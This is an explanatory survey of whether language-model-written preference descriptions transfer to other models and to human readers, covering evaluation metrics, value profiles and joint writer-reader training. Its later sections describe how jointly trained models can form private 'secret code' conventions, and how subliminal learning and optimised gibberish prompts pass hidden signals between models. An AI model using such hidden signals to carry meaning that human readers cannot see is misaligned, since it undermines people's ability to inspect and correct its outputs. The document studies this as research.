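# Transfer of written preference descriptions to other models and to human readers

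## Preference descriptions, their writers and their readers

A preference description is a short text about what a particular person likes, dislikes or values. A language model usually writes it from a record of that person's past choices. Most of the work on such texts comes from recommender systems, which decide which films, books or hotels to show a customer. For a long time, these systems stored each customer's taste as a list of numbers. Language models made it practical to store a paragraph of prose instead. This raises the question of whether the paragraph is useful to any reader other than the model it was written for.

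In an example from *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation* (Dai, Zhou and Joachims, 2024), a language model received a list of one person's film ratings, including three out of five for *As Good as It Gets*, three for *The Fifth Element* and five for *Ferris Bueller's Day Off*. The model had to explain, in under a hundred words and without quoting titles, why the person likes some films and not others. It wrote that the person seems to enjoy complex characters, engaging storylines and a mix of drama and comedy, and is less fond of overly complex plots or excessive violence. It also named six films, despite the instruction. A model that sees this description but not the ratings must then predict the person's score for *Die Hard* or, in another version of the test, whether the person prefers *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade* or *In the Line of Fire*.

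The person is the film-watcher, the writer is the model that wrote the paragraph, and the reader is whoever receives the paragraph and has to guess. The score for *Die Hard* is a held-out choice, meaning one the person really made, which the writer did not see and the reader must predict. The reader can be the writer itself in a fresh session, an unrelated model, or a human. The reader always predicts the person's choices, not the writer's.

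The same set-up can be used beyond films. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had models write descriptions of people's values from their answers to opinion surveys, their moral judgments, or their verdicts on whether a text was toxic or hateful. The held-out choice is then another answer from the same person.

### Vectors, parameters and raw history

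The older way to record a taste is a learned vector. In matrix factorisation, which Dai and colleagues used for comparison, the system gives every person $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and every film $i$ a list $q_i$ (fifteen numbers each, in their version). It predicts the rating by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \sum_{k=1}^{15} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

Training adjusts the fifteen numbers for each person and each film until the predicted ratings come close to the recorded ones. This procedure doesn't give any single number a meaning of its own. Reordering the numbers in the same way for every person and every film would leave all the predictions unchanged. So a person's vector is useful only with the film vectors from the same training run. It doesn't work in another company's system, which has different film vectors, and a human who reads the fifteen numbers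 learns nothing about the person's taste.

A language model can also take in a vector as a soft prompt, which is one or more learned vectors that enter the model where words normally would but don't correspond to any words. One obstacle is that a vector from a recommender generally has the wrong number of entries for the language model's input. *UQABench* (2025), a benchmark for this way of personalising answers, needs a trained adapter to convert it. Soft prompts trained for each customer inside the language model avoid that step, but *Don't Start Over* (2026) points out that they stop working when the provider changes models. The provider then has to retrain every customer's prompt or train a separate migration step to carry the prompts over, for instance from a LLaMA model to a Qwen model.

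One can also alter the model itself by training a small set of extra weights for each person. These weights adjust specific matrices in one network. They might not fit a different network, and if they did, they would adjust matrices that do different things.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* that vectors and personal weights are so tightly coupled to the original model's architecture and training objective that a new application cannot use them. By their strict standard, any model should be able to use a portable record for any task, without further fine-tuning or an adapter. Text meets the formal part of this standard because language models all accept text and people can read it. Only experiments can show whether it is useful to either.

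The claim that soft prompts "cannot be handed over" is also slightly too strong. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for image tasks on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gave a newer relative, Qwen3.5-9B, either the raw vectors or a verbal version of each prompt. The vectors did better on 18 of 20 datasets, by 2.3 points of detection accuracy on average. Most of the vectors' value was still lost in the transfer, and the test concerned image recognition, not preferences. But the result is a warning against assuming that a verbal version always transfers best between closely related models, although human readers cannot use the vectors at all.

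A person's raw history, such as old ratings or reviews, is already text that anyone can read, so one can paste it into the prompt and skip the writer. If only prediction matters, this is often the better choice. Sorensen and colleagues found that a person's raw answers carried the most usable information (roughly, the drop in prediction loss that a given kind of reader can get from a text). Descriptions written from those answers by their best writer kept over 70 per cent of that information on the four large datasets. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of loss in *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles*. On a ranking score where higher is better, their film recommender reached 0.054 using the list of past films, 0.049 using descriptions of up to 512 tokens (word pieces), and 0.032 using descriptions of up to 64 tokens.

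In return, the description offers mostly brevity and generality. In the study by Gao and colleagues, raw histories of only a few films, including blurbs and reviews, averaged 465 words, and human readers spent about 35 seconds on each question. Descriptions from the trained writer averaged 256 words, and readers spent about 29 seconds on each question. Real customers have far longer histories. Liu and colleagues add that long histories take a lot of computation to process and are noisy, so the model must work out the pattern again each time it makes a prediction.

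Text descriptions can also outperform vectors. Gao and colleagues' trained descriptions beat every vector-based system in their comparison on books, but lost to two of them on films. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* reports that predictors using text profiles do substantially better than collaborative filtering (predicting from the choices of similar customers, as matrix factorisation does) when the person has little history, and stay competitive as the history grows.

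### An early encoder and decoder

The film example comes from a system that its designers called a language-based factorization model, by analogy with matrix factorisation. The encoder is a call to a language model that turns the person's ratings into a prose description. The decoder is a second call that receives the description and a new film, or a pair of films, and makes the prediction. The second call never receives the ratings, so its only information about the person is the description.

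Dai and colleagues tried this on 300 users of the film site MovieLens, each with exactly 150 ratings. They varied how many ratings the writer saw and set three tasks: predict a score, pick which of two films the user rated higher, or pick which of two films the user had watched. For comparison, they had the same language models predict directly from the ratings. On the two tasks with pairs, predictions from the descriptions were not systematically less accurate than direct predictions. Direct prediction was better for exact scores when the rating history was long. Matrix factorisation did worse than the descriptions when it had little training data, but improved greatly when it could also train on other users' ratings, which the untrained language models could not use.

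The experiment's main results come from Llama 2 13B, a model now many generations old. Surprisingly, 50-word descriptions predicted scores about as well as 200-word descriptions and did only modestly worse on the pairs. The reported runs appear to use the same model as writer and reader. That was a sensible way to test whether the arrangement works at all, but it didn't test whether any other reader could use the descriptions. Dai and colleagues left how people would interpret them to future work.

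Later systems kept the writer and the reader but began to train one or both. Sorensen and colleagues train only the reader, on thousands of descriptions paired with answers. Gao and colleagues train both, and reward the writer when the reader, a recommender, ranks the right film highly. Training improves predictions but makes it harder to tell what the text contributes, because a writer and a reader trained towards the same score could develop conventions that no other reader shares.

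### The question of the second reader

A reader's gain is how much better it predicts people's held-out choices when given a writer's descriptions of those people. The gain is measured against the same reader's predictions without the descriptions, its no-description baseline. Cross-reader transfer occurs when descriptions that produce a gain for the original reader also produce one, relative to its own baseline, for a different reader that the writer was not trained or tuned to serve.

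The baseline has to be the second reader's own accuracy without the description, because that accuracy varies between readers. For example, a model that knows which films are popular will guess many ratings correctly before reading anything about the person.

If a description improves only the original reader's predictions, its success may rest on model-specific cues, which are features of the text that improve this model's predictions but aren't part of the words' ordinary meaning. Such a cue might be a certain word order, or a stock phrase that the writer uses for one type of customer and not for another. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case as a "secret code" that only the recommender can understand. If the same description also helps an unrelated model and a human stranger, it is more plausible that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the sentences. Neither result is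 conclusive, since different models can share quirks and a reader can fail for reasons unrelated to the text.

Llama 2 repeatedly named films in its descriptions. One description, written from thirty ratings, is little more than a list of films the person likes (*The Imitation Game* and *The Matrix*), dislikes (*Suicide Squad*) or has mixed opinions on (*Inglourious Basterds*). A title has a public meaning, so it is not a private cue, but it only helps a reader who knows the film. A human who has seen none of these films would get very little from the description, while almost any large language model could use it. The human's failure would not show that Llama 2 had invented a code.

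### Moving a description and correcting it

Transfer matters partly because a written description could, in principle, carry a customer's preferences from one service to another, or from one model to its replacement within the same service. Liu and colleagues give the example of a music service that has no record of a customer's long film-viewing history and so has to learn their tastes from scratch. But a description that depends on cues peculiar to the first model would look sensible without helping the new one, and the new service couldn't tell this from the text alone.

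People can't inspect a vector that represents their preferences. Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* that customers who want different recommendations would then have to change their interaction history substantially. With a written description, they could delete a wrong sentence or add a missing one. For this to work, the person has to understand the text, and the model that acts on it has to respond to the same meaning that the person sees.

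In the system built by Ramos and colleagues, Llama 2 or Mistral writes the description, and a small GPT-2 model, trained on descriptions paired with ratings, reads it. They took 200 customers whose descriptions expressed no preference about some feature, had a model add a liking for it to each description, and counted how many of the top ten recommendations had that feature. They reported that the number rose for every feature they tried.

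A reproduction two years later makes this look much less secure. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) confirmed the system's accuracy figures and then ran their own editing test. They replaced a description of someone who likes romantic comedies with one of someone whose favourite genre is crime and mystery thrillers, and scored 330 romance, action and crime titles under each. Predicted ratings rose by nearly the same amount across genres, with increases of 0.086 stars for crime and 0.059 for romance, a difference well within chance. The share of crime titles in the top fifty rose from 28 to 30 per cent. They also shifted the network's internal state directly from romance towards crime. The output of a probe trained to read that state changed completely from romance to crime, but the rankings barely changed.

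Mamie and van den Bergh think the fitted reader had mainly learned to work out from the text how generous a rater the person is. It had trained only on films that people had chosen and reviewed, so it had no examples of a mismatch between a taste and a film, and it could keep its error low by adding a personal offset to a film's usual rating. When it had to pick out a film the person went on to review from among 99 others, it did barely better than chance, or no better, depending on whether it was given film descriptions as well as titles. A matrix factorisation trained to rank films did far better on the same data. They attribute the poor result to the reader's training objective, not to the use of text.

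Ramos and colleagues edited 200 real descriptions and looked at features mentioned in reviews, while the reproduction used three short hand-written descriptions and broad genres. These differences between the editing tests may explain some of the disagreement. The near-chance result at picking out the right film is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a person could read their description, find it accurate, change "romantic comedies" to "crime thrillers", and get almost the same list of films as before, even though any human reader would have understood the edit.

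## How to measure what a description tells a reader

Mamie and van den Bergh found that a reader can score well without getting much from the description. Measuring how much the description helps therefore requires testing the reader on the same held-out choices with and without it.

### Gains in accuracy and in log loss

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out choices that the reader gets right. If $d$ stands for the description and $\varnothing$ for a blank in its place, the gain of a reader $r$ is

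$$G_{\text{acc}}(r) = \text{Acc}_r(d) - \text{Acc}_r(\varnothing)$$

Accuracy depends only on the reader's top guess. If a description raises the reader's confidence in the right film from 55 to 90 per cent, accuracy stays the same, because the guess was already right. Log loss registers the change. For this score the reader gives a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on one choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The loss is zero if the reader was certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gain is the drop in average loss over $n$ held-out choices:

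$$L_r(d) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_r(y_i \mid x_i, d_i), \qquad G_{\text{log}}(r) = L_r(\varnothing) - L_r(d)$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $y_i$ is the person's answer and $d_i$ is the description of that person. The order of subtraction is the reverse of the one for accuracy because a lower loss is better. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-two logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

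In this invented example, two models each predict 100 choices between pairs of films. Model A has no knowledge of films, so without a description it can only guess at random. Model B was trained on plenty of text about which films are popular. Both are well calibrated, meaning that the probability each gives to its guesses matches how often they are right.

| Invented example | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with description | Gain | Log loss without | Log loss with | Gain |
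|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 nats |
| Model B | 68% | 70% | 2 points | 0.627 | 0.611 | 0.016 nats |

Model A got nearly all of its skill from the description and Model B almost none, but someone who looked only at their scores with the description would think that both had gained equally from it.

A third model, Model C, also goes from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, but it gives 95 per cent probability to every guess it makes with the description. Each of its 30 mistakes adds about 3 nats to the total loss, so its average loss is 0.935 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each option 50 per cent. Its accuracy gain is therefore 20 points, but its log-loss gain is −0.24 nats. A film service could still use Model C if it only needed the top guess, but not if it relied on the probabilities to decide when to ask the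 customer.

*Textual User Taste* (2026) gives an example of a high baseline. It measured how well a language model predicted people's future listening, using mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right item's position in a ranked list). The model scored 0.656 without a taste description and 0.776 with one, so it could reach most of its final score without the description. With another person's description, the score fell to 0.477, so extra text alone didn't produce the 0.12 gain.

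### Dividing one gain by another

The obvious way to put a number on cross-reader transfer is to divide the new reader's gain by the original reader's:

$$T = \frac{G(\text{new reader})}{G(\text{original reader})}$$

A transfer ratio of 1 means the new reader gained as much from the description as the original reader did, and a ratio of 0 means the new reader gained nothing. If the original reader's gain was positive, a negative ratio means the description made the new reader's predictions worse.

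If the writer had tuned its description for Model A and then passed it to Model B, the transfer ratio would be 0.10 in accuracy and about 0.19 in log loss. The ratios may be low because the description mainly shows that the person likes popular films, and Model B was already predicting those choices correctly. They don't show that Model B failed to understand most of the description. In the other direction, the accuracy ratio would be 10, but this wouldn't mean that Model A is ten times better at reading. A transfer ratio therefore means little without both readers' baselines.

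Dividing by a small gain causes worse problems. If the original reader gained one point, with a margin of error of two points, the ratio could be almost anything. If both readers' scores fell, the ratio would still be positive. If both gains were tiny and equal, the ratio would be 1 even though the description barely helped either reader. It is safer to report both gains with their margins of error, and to divide only when the original reader's gain is clearly above zero.

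Averages can also hide that two readers gained on different choices. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed a score for single cases. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model trained with the input gives to the right answer, minus the same logarithm for a model trained without the input. If the input raises the probability of the person's actual choice from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is one bit. The score is negative when the input makes the right answer look less likely. On standard language tasks, the correlations between different models' scores were above 0.80 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The same comparison could show whether a preference description helps two readers on the same choices.

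### Usable information belongs to a class of readers

The log-loss gain has a theoretical counterpart in V-information, or usable information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced it because the classical measure, Shannon's mutual information, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose someone encrypts the description of a film-watcher. A reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing about the person's choices, but by Shannon's measure it carries as much information about them as before, because an unlimited observer could break the code.

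Sorensen and colleagues needed a version that takes the question into account, because a description of someone's values predicts nothing until there is something to judge. They used

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A \to B \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid \varnothing, C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid A, C)$$

In this setting $A$ is the description, $B$ the person's answer and $C$ the question. The symbol $\mathcal{V}$ stands for a class of readers, such as all the predictors that one could make from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, by fine-tuning it. Each $H$ term is the lowest average log loss that any member of the class can achieve:

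$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid A, C) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[a, c](b)\right]$$

The function $f$ takes a description $a$ and a question $c$ and assigns a probability to the answer $b$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over people and questions, and "inf" selects the best predictor in the class. In $H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid \varnothing, C)$, the predictor receives the question with a blank for the description, so it can still use the information in the question. For instance, most people will call a violent threat toxic, so predicting that answer does not add to a description's score. The difference between the two terms is the information that predictors in the class can extract from the description beyond what they get from the question.

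The best predictor with the description can be a different member of the class from the best one without it. Xu and colleagues also require every class to include predictors that ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A single frozen model doesn't meet this requirement, because a misleading description can still affect its predictions. Its log-loss gain from a description is therefore not strictly V-information, and it can be negative.

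The amount of usable information in a text depends on the class of readers. A larger class that contains every predictor in a smaller one does at least as well, both with and without the description. But the description can still reduce the larger class's loss by less, much as Model B gained less than Model A because it already did better without the description.

Computation can also create usable information, although it can't increase Shannon information. A writer that turns a hundred ratings into a paragraph can't add information about the person, but it can point out patterns that some readers would miss in a long list. Those readers could predict better from the paragraph than from the ratings.

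Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, estimated usable information separately for machines and for people, using product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, the machine-usable information in listings, which here concerns an AI agent's decision to select or pass over a product, rose by 0.143 bits. Tests with people on the same listings found little or no change in human-usable information, which concerns people's own decisions. The machines and people were therefore predicting different things, whereas with a preference description they would be predicting the same thing.

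In practice nobody can search a whole class of models for the best one, so Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model, one with the input and one with a blank, and compare their losses on held-out data. If training goes badly, the estimate can be negative even though the true quantity can't. Overtraining is a particular risk. After ten passes through the training data, their estimates of usable information were at their lowest but accuracy had slipped only slightly, because the models assigned less probability to the correct answers long before their predictions became wrong.

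### The value-profile study

Sorensen and colleagues applied this method to six datasets. OpinionQA contains about 10,000 Americans' answers to 77 survey questions. In the hate-speech dataset, 864 people judged online comments, and in DICES, 160 people judged whether conversations were toxic. ValuePrism contains moral judgments. The two small datasets are Habermas-Likert, with 259 people's positions on British political questions, and PRISM, in which about 1,400 people chose between chatbot replies.

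For each person, a writer model received a random part of the answers, and the rest were held out. The writer was prompted to list the values or beliefs that the person might have, keeping them general rather than tied to a particular question. It could speculate as long as the list was exhaustive. Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro each served as the writer, and none were trained for the task.

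The reader was always Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on half of the people and tested on the other half, with five random splits. Sorensen and colleagues trained one copy with descriptions and another without any information about the person. They also trained copies that received the person's past answers directly, up to 32 of them on the larger datasets. Then they calculated how much of the information in the past answers the description kept:

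$$\text{preserved} = \frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{description} \to \text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{I_{\mathcal{V}}(\text{past answers} \to \text{answer} \mid \text{question})}$$

This preserved-information ratio compares two texts for one class of readers, so a description could preserve 90 per cent of the information for one reader and be useless to every other. The transfer ratio instead compares how two readers do with the same text.

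The results on the four large datasets, in nats, were as follows, with the preserved share in brackets.

| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B as writer | Gemma 2 27B as writer | Gemini 1.5 Pro as writer | Past answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.069 (43%) | 0.120 (76%) | 0.117 (74%) | 0.158 |
| Hate speech | 0.014 (18%) | 0.026 (33%) | 0.060 (76%) | 0.079 |
| DICES | −0.015 (−14%) | −0.038 (−36%) | 0.074 (71%) | 0.105 |
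| ValuePrism | 0.220 (72%) | 0.237 (78%) | 0.286 (94%) | 0.305 |

Only Gemini's descriptions kept over 70 per cent on all four datasets. They raised the reader's accuracy from 52.0 to 60.3 per cent on OpinionQA, from 70.5 to 74.8 on hate speech, from 71.8 to 75.7 on DICES and from 59.2 to 77.3 on ValuePrism. The larger Gemma's descriptions did as well as Gemini's on OpinionQA but kept less than half as much on hate speech.

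ValuePrism's high figures need a qualification, because its "raters" aren't people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in the dataset as a rater with its own verdicts. The writer had to infer something like "respect for autonomy" from a series of judgments, which is presumably easier than summing up a person. The reader gained 0.358 nats from the actual name of the value, more than from the past verdicts. So a reader can learn more from the right short text than from a long list of examples.

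On DICES, the reader did slightly worse with the Gemma writers' descriptions than with none, and the 27B model's descriptions were worse than the 9B model's. The same kind of reader gained from Gemini's descriptions and from past answers, so improvement was possible on this dataset. True V-information can't be negative, so the negative values must come from imperfect estimation. The reader trained on only about 80 of the dataset's 160 people, and it may have learned accidental links between phrases and answers that didn't hold for the other 80. Even if it did, the Gemma writers left out or buried something about these people that Gemini's descriptions conveyed.

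The small datasets are too noisy to support firm conclusions, especially when the denominator of the preserved share is small. On PRISM, the past answers gave the reader 0.009 nats and Gemini's descriptions gave 0.020, so the preserved share is 220 per cent. A share above 100 per cent is possible in principle, because computation can create usable information. But the margins of error on the losses were 0.006 to 0.008 nats, nearly as large as the denominator.

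The choice of baseline also matters. On OpinionQA, demographic facts, including party and ideology, gave the reader 0.128 nats, slightly more than the 0.117 from Gemini's descriptions. Subtracting one gain from the other doesn't show what the descriptions add to the demographics. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains that two sources may cover different aspects of the answer, and recommends giving the model the baseline information in both runs and adding the new source in only one. On OpinionQA, a copy of the reader that received both texts gained 0.158 nats, so the descriptions added 0.030 nats to the demographics.

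### Do the predictions follow the meaning?

Sorensen and colleagues expected the descriptions to work through their ordinary meaning, because they had trained only the reader and not the writer. To check, they ran the reader on a question with 100 different descriptions and picked the two that led to the most different predictions. They then gave Gemini the question, both descriptions and both sets of predicted probabilities, and asked it to match each description to its prediction.

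In one case, the question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. One description put the collective good above individual needs, and its matching prediction gave 94 per cent to "immoral". The other expressed a strong belief in individual liberty, and its matching prediction gave 92 per cent to "moral". Gemini matched the two descriptions to the two predictions correctly in 80 per cent of cases on PRISM and in 90 to 96 per cent on the other five datasets. Chance would give 50 per cent on each dataset.

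This is good evidence that the reader hadn't learned a purely arbitrary code, and a much better result than the near-identical rankings that Mamie and van den Bergh got from opposite tastes. But the test used only the pairs with the greatest contrast, and the judge was the model that had written the descriptions. The test also covered only the direction of a prediction, not its size. The reader might move its prediction towards "not toxic" for the ordinary reason that a description mentions tolerance of rude language, and still have learned from its training data how far to move when this writer uses that phrase.

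### Fitted and untrained readers

The main results used different models as writer and reader, but they don't cleanly test cross-reader transfer because the reader was a fitted reader. It had trained on that writer's descriptions and the matching answers, for about 80 people on DICES and about 5,000 on OpinionQA. Testing it on new people keeps it from relying on memory of individuals, but it can still use the writer's habits because the same writer described the new people. For example, if Gemini tends to write "context matters" about people who rarely call anything toxic, the reader can learn that connection even though the phrase doesn't mean that.

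In another experiment, Sorensen and colleagues replaced each person's own description with whichever of eight shared descriptions best fitted that person's past answers, and trained a reader on the result. On DICES, the eight texts preserved 93 per cent of the usable information, against 71 per cent for Gemini's individual descriptions. This is useful for understanding how people disagree over toxicity, but it is weak evidence about what the descriptions tell a reader. With only eight texts, a trained reader could learn the typical answers that go with each one, just as it could for labels numbered one to eight.

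Success by an untrained reader would be stronger evidence of transfer than success by a fitted one, since an untrained reader has had no chance to learn what this writer's phrases tend to go with. Failure by an untrained reader is weaker evidence that the description is uninformative, because the reader may simply not know how to turn a list of values into survey answers. If a well-trained fitted reader gains nothing either, the text probably contains little that kind of model can use. All the models in the study were from Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Sorensen and colleagues saw no reason to think the results depended on this, but they didn't test it.

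They tried Gemma 2 9B as a reader without training it on the dataset in question. The instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained to follow requests, was more accurate than the base version on five of the six datasets, but the base version had the lower log loss on four of the six because its probabilities were better calibrated. Averaging the weights of readers trained on the other five datasets gave a loss equal to or lower than the base version's on all six, although that averaged reader had already been trained on descriptions. The fully trained readers did best. These comparisons rank readers by their scores, so they don't show how much the text improved each untrained reader's predictions.

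The instruction-tuned models that people use are often poorly calibrated. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared such Gemma and Qwen models with their base versions and found worse calibration in all ten cases. When one of these models serves as an untrained reader, its results can resemble those of the invented Model C, with a clear gain in accuracy and none in log loss. The model may interpret the description correctly but assign the wrong confidence to its predictions. Reporting both gains makes this problem visible. A simple correction to the reader's confidence, fitted on other people's answers, should remove part of the problem without teaching the reader much about the writer's phrasing.

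A compromise is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimated usable information this way for models that are too expensive to fine-tune. They used one prompt whose examples included the inputs and another whose examples left them blank. Across seven language datasets, estimates from different sets of examples had an average correlation of 0.55, but in almost a quarter of cases the correlation was below 0.3. Preference descriptions add another problem, because examples from the same writer would teach the reader some of that writer's habits.

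Lu and colleagues also found that estimates agreed much better between closely related models than between distant ones, probably because related models share architecture and training data. So a high transfer ratio from one size of Gemma to another is less impressive than the same ratio from Gemma to another company's model.

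## How a description can come to work for one reader only

Model-specific cues are most likely to develop when the writer and the reader train together, since each can adapt to the other. Gao and colleagues trained their film recommender this way, with a method they call LangPTune, which could lead the writer and reader to form conventions that other readers don't share.

### A writer and a reader that train together

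The writer in LangPTune is a small chat model, either Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2B. It receives four films or series that an Amazon customer has reviewed, along with the catalogue entries and the reviews, and writes a description $p$. The reader is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It compares the description with the catalogue entry $d_i$ of each of about 10,500 items:

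$$\text{sim}(p, d_i) = \Phi(p) \cdot \Phi(d_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the embedding model, and the dot combines the two lists as in matrix factorisation. The reader ranks all the items by this score. The held-out choice is the fifth item the customer reviewed, and the ranking quality $U$ depends on how high that item ranks. By the standard formula for a single correct item, $U$ is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

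To train the writer, the system samples two descriptions of the same customer, $p$ and $p'$, and the reader ranks the catalogue with each. If $p$ puts the fifth item higher, training raises the probability of $p$ relative to $p'$. The objective for one update is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi}\left[\,U(p) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the writer, treated as a probability distribution over the descriptions it might produce for a given customer, and $\pi_t$ is the writer before the update. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger $\eta$ makes movement cheaper. This problem has an exact solution:

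$$\pi_{t+1}(p) \propto \pi_t(p)\, e^{\eta U(p)}$$

The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible description. It is the same for both samples, though, so it cancels when one compares them. LangPTune therefore trains the writer to make this squared error small:

$$\left(U(p) - U(p') - \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(p)}{\pi_t(p)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(p')}{\pi_t(p')}\right]\right)^2$$

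Gao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1 and rescale $U$ within each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If $p$ scores one standard deviation above the mean and $p'$ one below, an exact update multiplies the odds of $p$ against $p'$ by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The reader trains too. It gets a description and a batch of items, one of which the customer later reviewed, and training raises that item's similarity to the description relative to the others. The Llama version went through five rounds. In each round, the reader trained on 2,500 batches using descriptions from the current writer, and then the writer trained on 500 batches using rankings from the current reader.

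Suppose the writer happens to open with "Visuals" slightly more often for customers who buy superhero films, and with "Storytelling" for customers who buy courtroom dramas. The reader's training would move descriptions that open with "Visuals" a little closer to superhero films. The writer would then score better by using that opening more consistently, and the next round would strengthen the link. Eventually the order of the headings could predict a customer's taste, even though it has no such meaning in English.

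### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty is meant to keep descriptions readable. The original writer is a chat model that produces normal prose and gives almost no probability to gibberish. Each update multiplies a string's old probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a string that starts with almost no probability stays improbable unless its reward is enormous. Gao and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, as a case where training did lead to "secret code" text.

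The penalty compares each writer with the one before it, not with the original chat model, so small changes can add up. If one phrasing had an advantage of 0.1 in rescaled reward at each of 500 exact updates, its odds would grow by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Real updates are far smaller than the exact solution, so this isn't an estimate of what happened in training, but it shows that the penalty doesn't limit the total drift.

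LangPTune has an optional second penalty on differences between the writer and its version at the start of the current round. Using validation data, Gao and colleagues chose a weight of 0.2 for Gemma and zero for Llama. The descriptions they later gave to people and to GPT-4 came from Llama, which was therefore trained without this penalty.

A bigger problem is that KL divergence depends on how probable a text is, not on what it means. Suppose the earlier writer opened with "Visuals" or "Storytelling" equally often, whoever the customer was. Making the opening depend entirely on the type of customer adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, to the divergence. With $\eta$ at 1, this change improves the objective if it raises the rescaled reward by more than 0.69. At the next update, the earlier writer already has the habit, so keeping it adds no divergence. The description would be as readable as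 before, and a human would probably never notice that its opening word encodes the type of customer.

People and GPT-4 predicted choices at least as well from LangPTune's trained descriptions as from untrained ones, so there is no sign that training turned the descriptions entirely into a code that only the recommender can read. The descriptions could still carry a small signal for the recommender on top of their ordinary meaning. Detecting it would require reordering the headings or swapping synonyms and checking whether the recommender's rankings get worse.

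### A writer that trains against a fixed reader

A private convention requires both models to change. If only the writer trains, the reader can't learn anything new, but the writer can still learn to exploit the reader's existing quirks. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of training each model alone. On films, with Llama as the writer, the ranking score was 0.023 with no training, 0.038 when only the writer trained, 0.046 when only the reader trained and 0.049 when both did.

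The writer raised the score by more than 60 per cent without any change to the reader. It may have included more accurate information about the customer, or it may have moved closer to the catalogue's wording, which would raise the similarity score by itself. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The descriptions did become much more similar to the right item's catalogue entry while getting only slightly longer.

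One sample from the jointly trained Llama shows how hard it is to separate wording that suits the reader model from real information about the customer. The customer had reviewed *Life of Pi*, *10 Cloverfield Lane*, *Inception* and *Kingsman*. With a limit of 128 tokens, the writer model described the customer as liking action films on Blu-ray, films sold as a Blu-ray with a digital copy, and "Blu-ray movies", and then listed the four titles. Many catalogue entries have "Blu-ray" in the title or category, so repeating the word probably makes the description more similar to those entries. The customer may also buy Blu-rays, which would help to predict their next purchase on Amazon, but the description is nearly useless as an account of their taste in films.

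Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give stronger evidence that text can affect a model without meaning anything, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They instructed a Qwen model to love a certain animal and collected 10,000 of its continuations of number sequences. Then they searched for a prompt that would make the same model, without the instruction, predict those numbers as well as possible. Its average loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the original instruction. A search that swaps one token at a time found meaningless strings like "-as fungal NK Willow school", which lowered the loss to 0.470, almost half the reduction the original instruction gave. None of the 20 prompts from this search named the animal.

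When Hu and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural text, the same search did no better than Qwen's default prompt. Their own method samples sentences from the model and keeps those that lower the loss most. It found fluent prompts that beat the gibberish, with a loss of 0.437, and 18 of 20 named the animal, so readability and accuracy don't have to conflict. LangPTune also samples whole descriptions from a language model, so it is more likely to find fluent prompts like these than gibberish. The scores all come from one model predicting its own outputs, not people's choices, so they don't show whether the strings would affect a different model.

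### Models that share a base

A writer and a reader may also share associations because both come from the same base model, even if nobody has trained them to work together. For example, one model family might use "quirky" mainly for the films of a few directors. A writer from that family would use the word to describe those directors' fans, and a reader from the same family would guess their preferences correctly. A human would interpret the word much more loosely.

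Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is evidence for hidden associations of this kind. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. After removing any references to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). The effect appears most consistently when the teacher and student share a base model.

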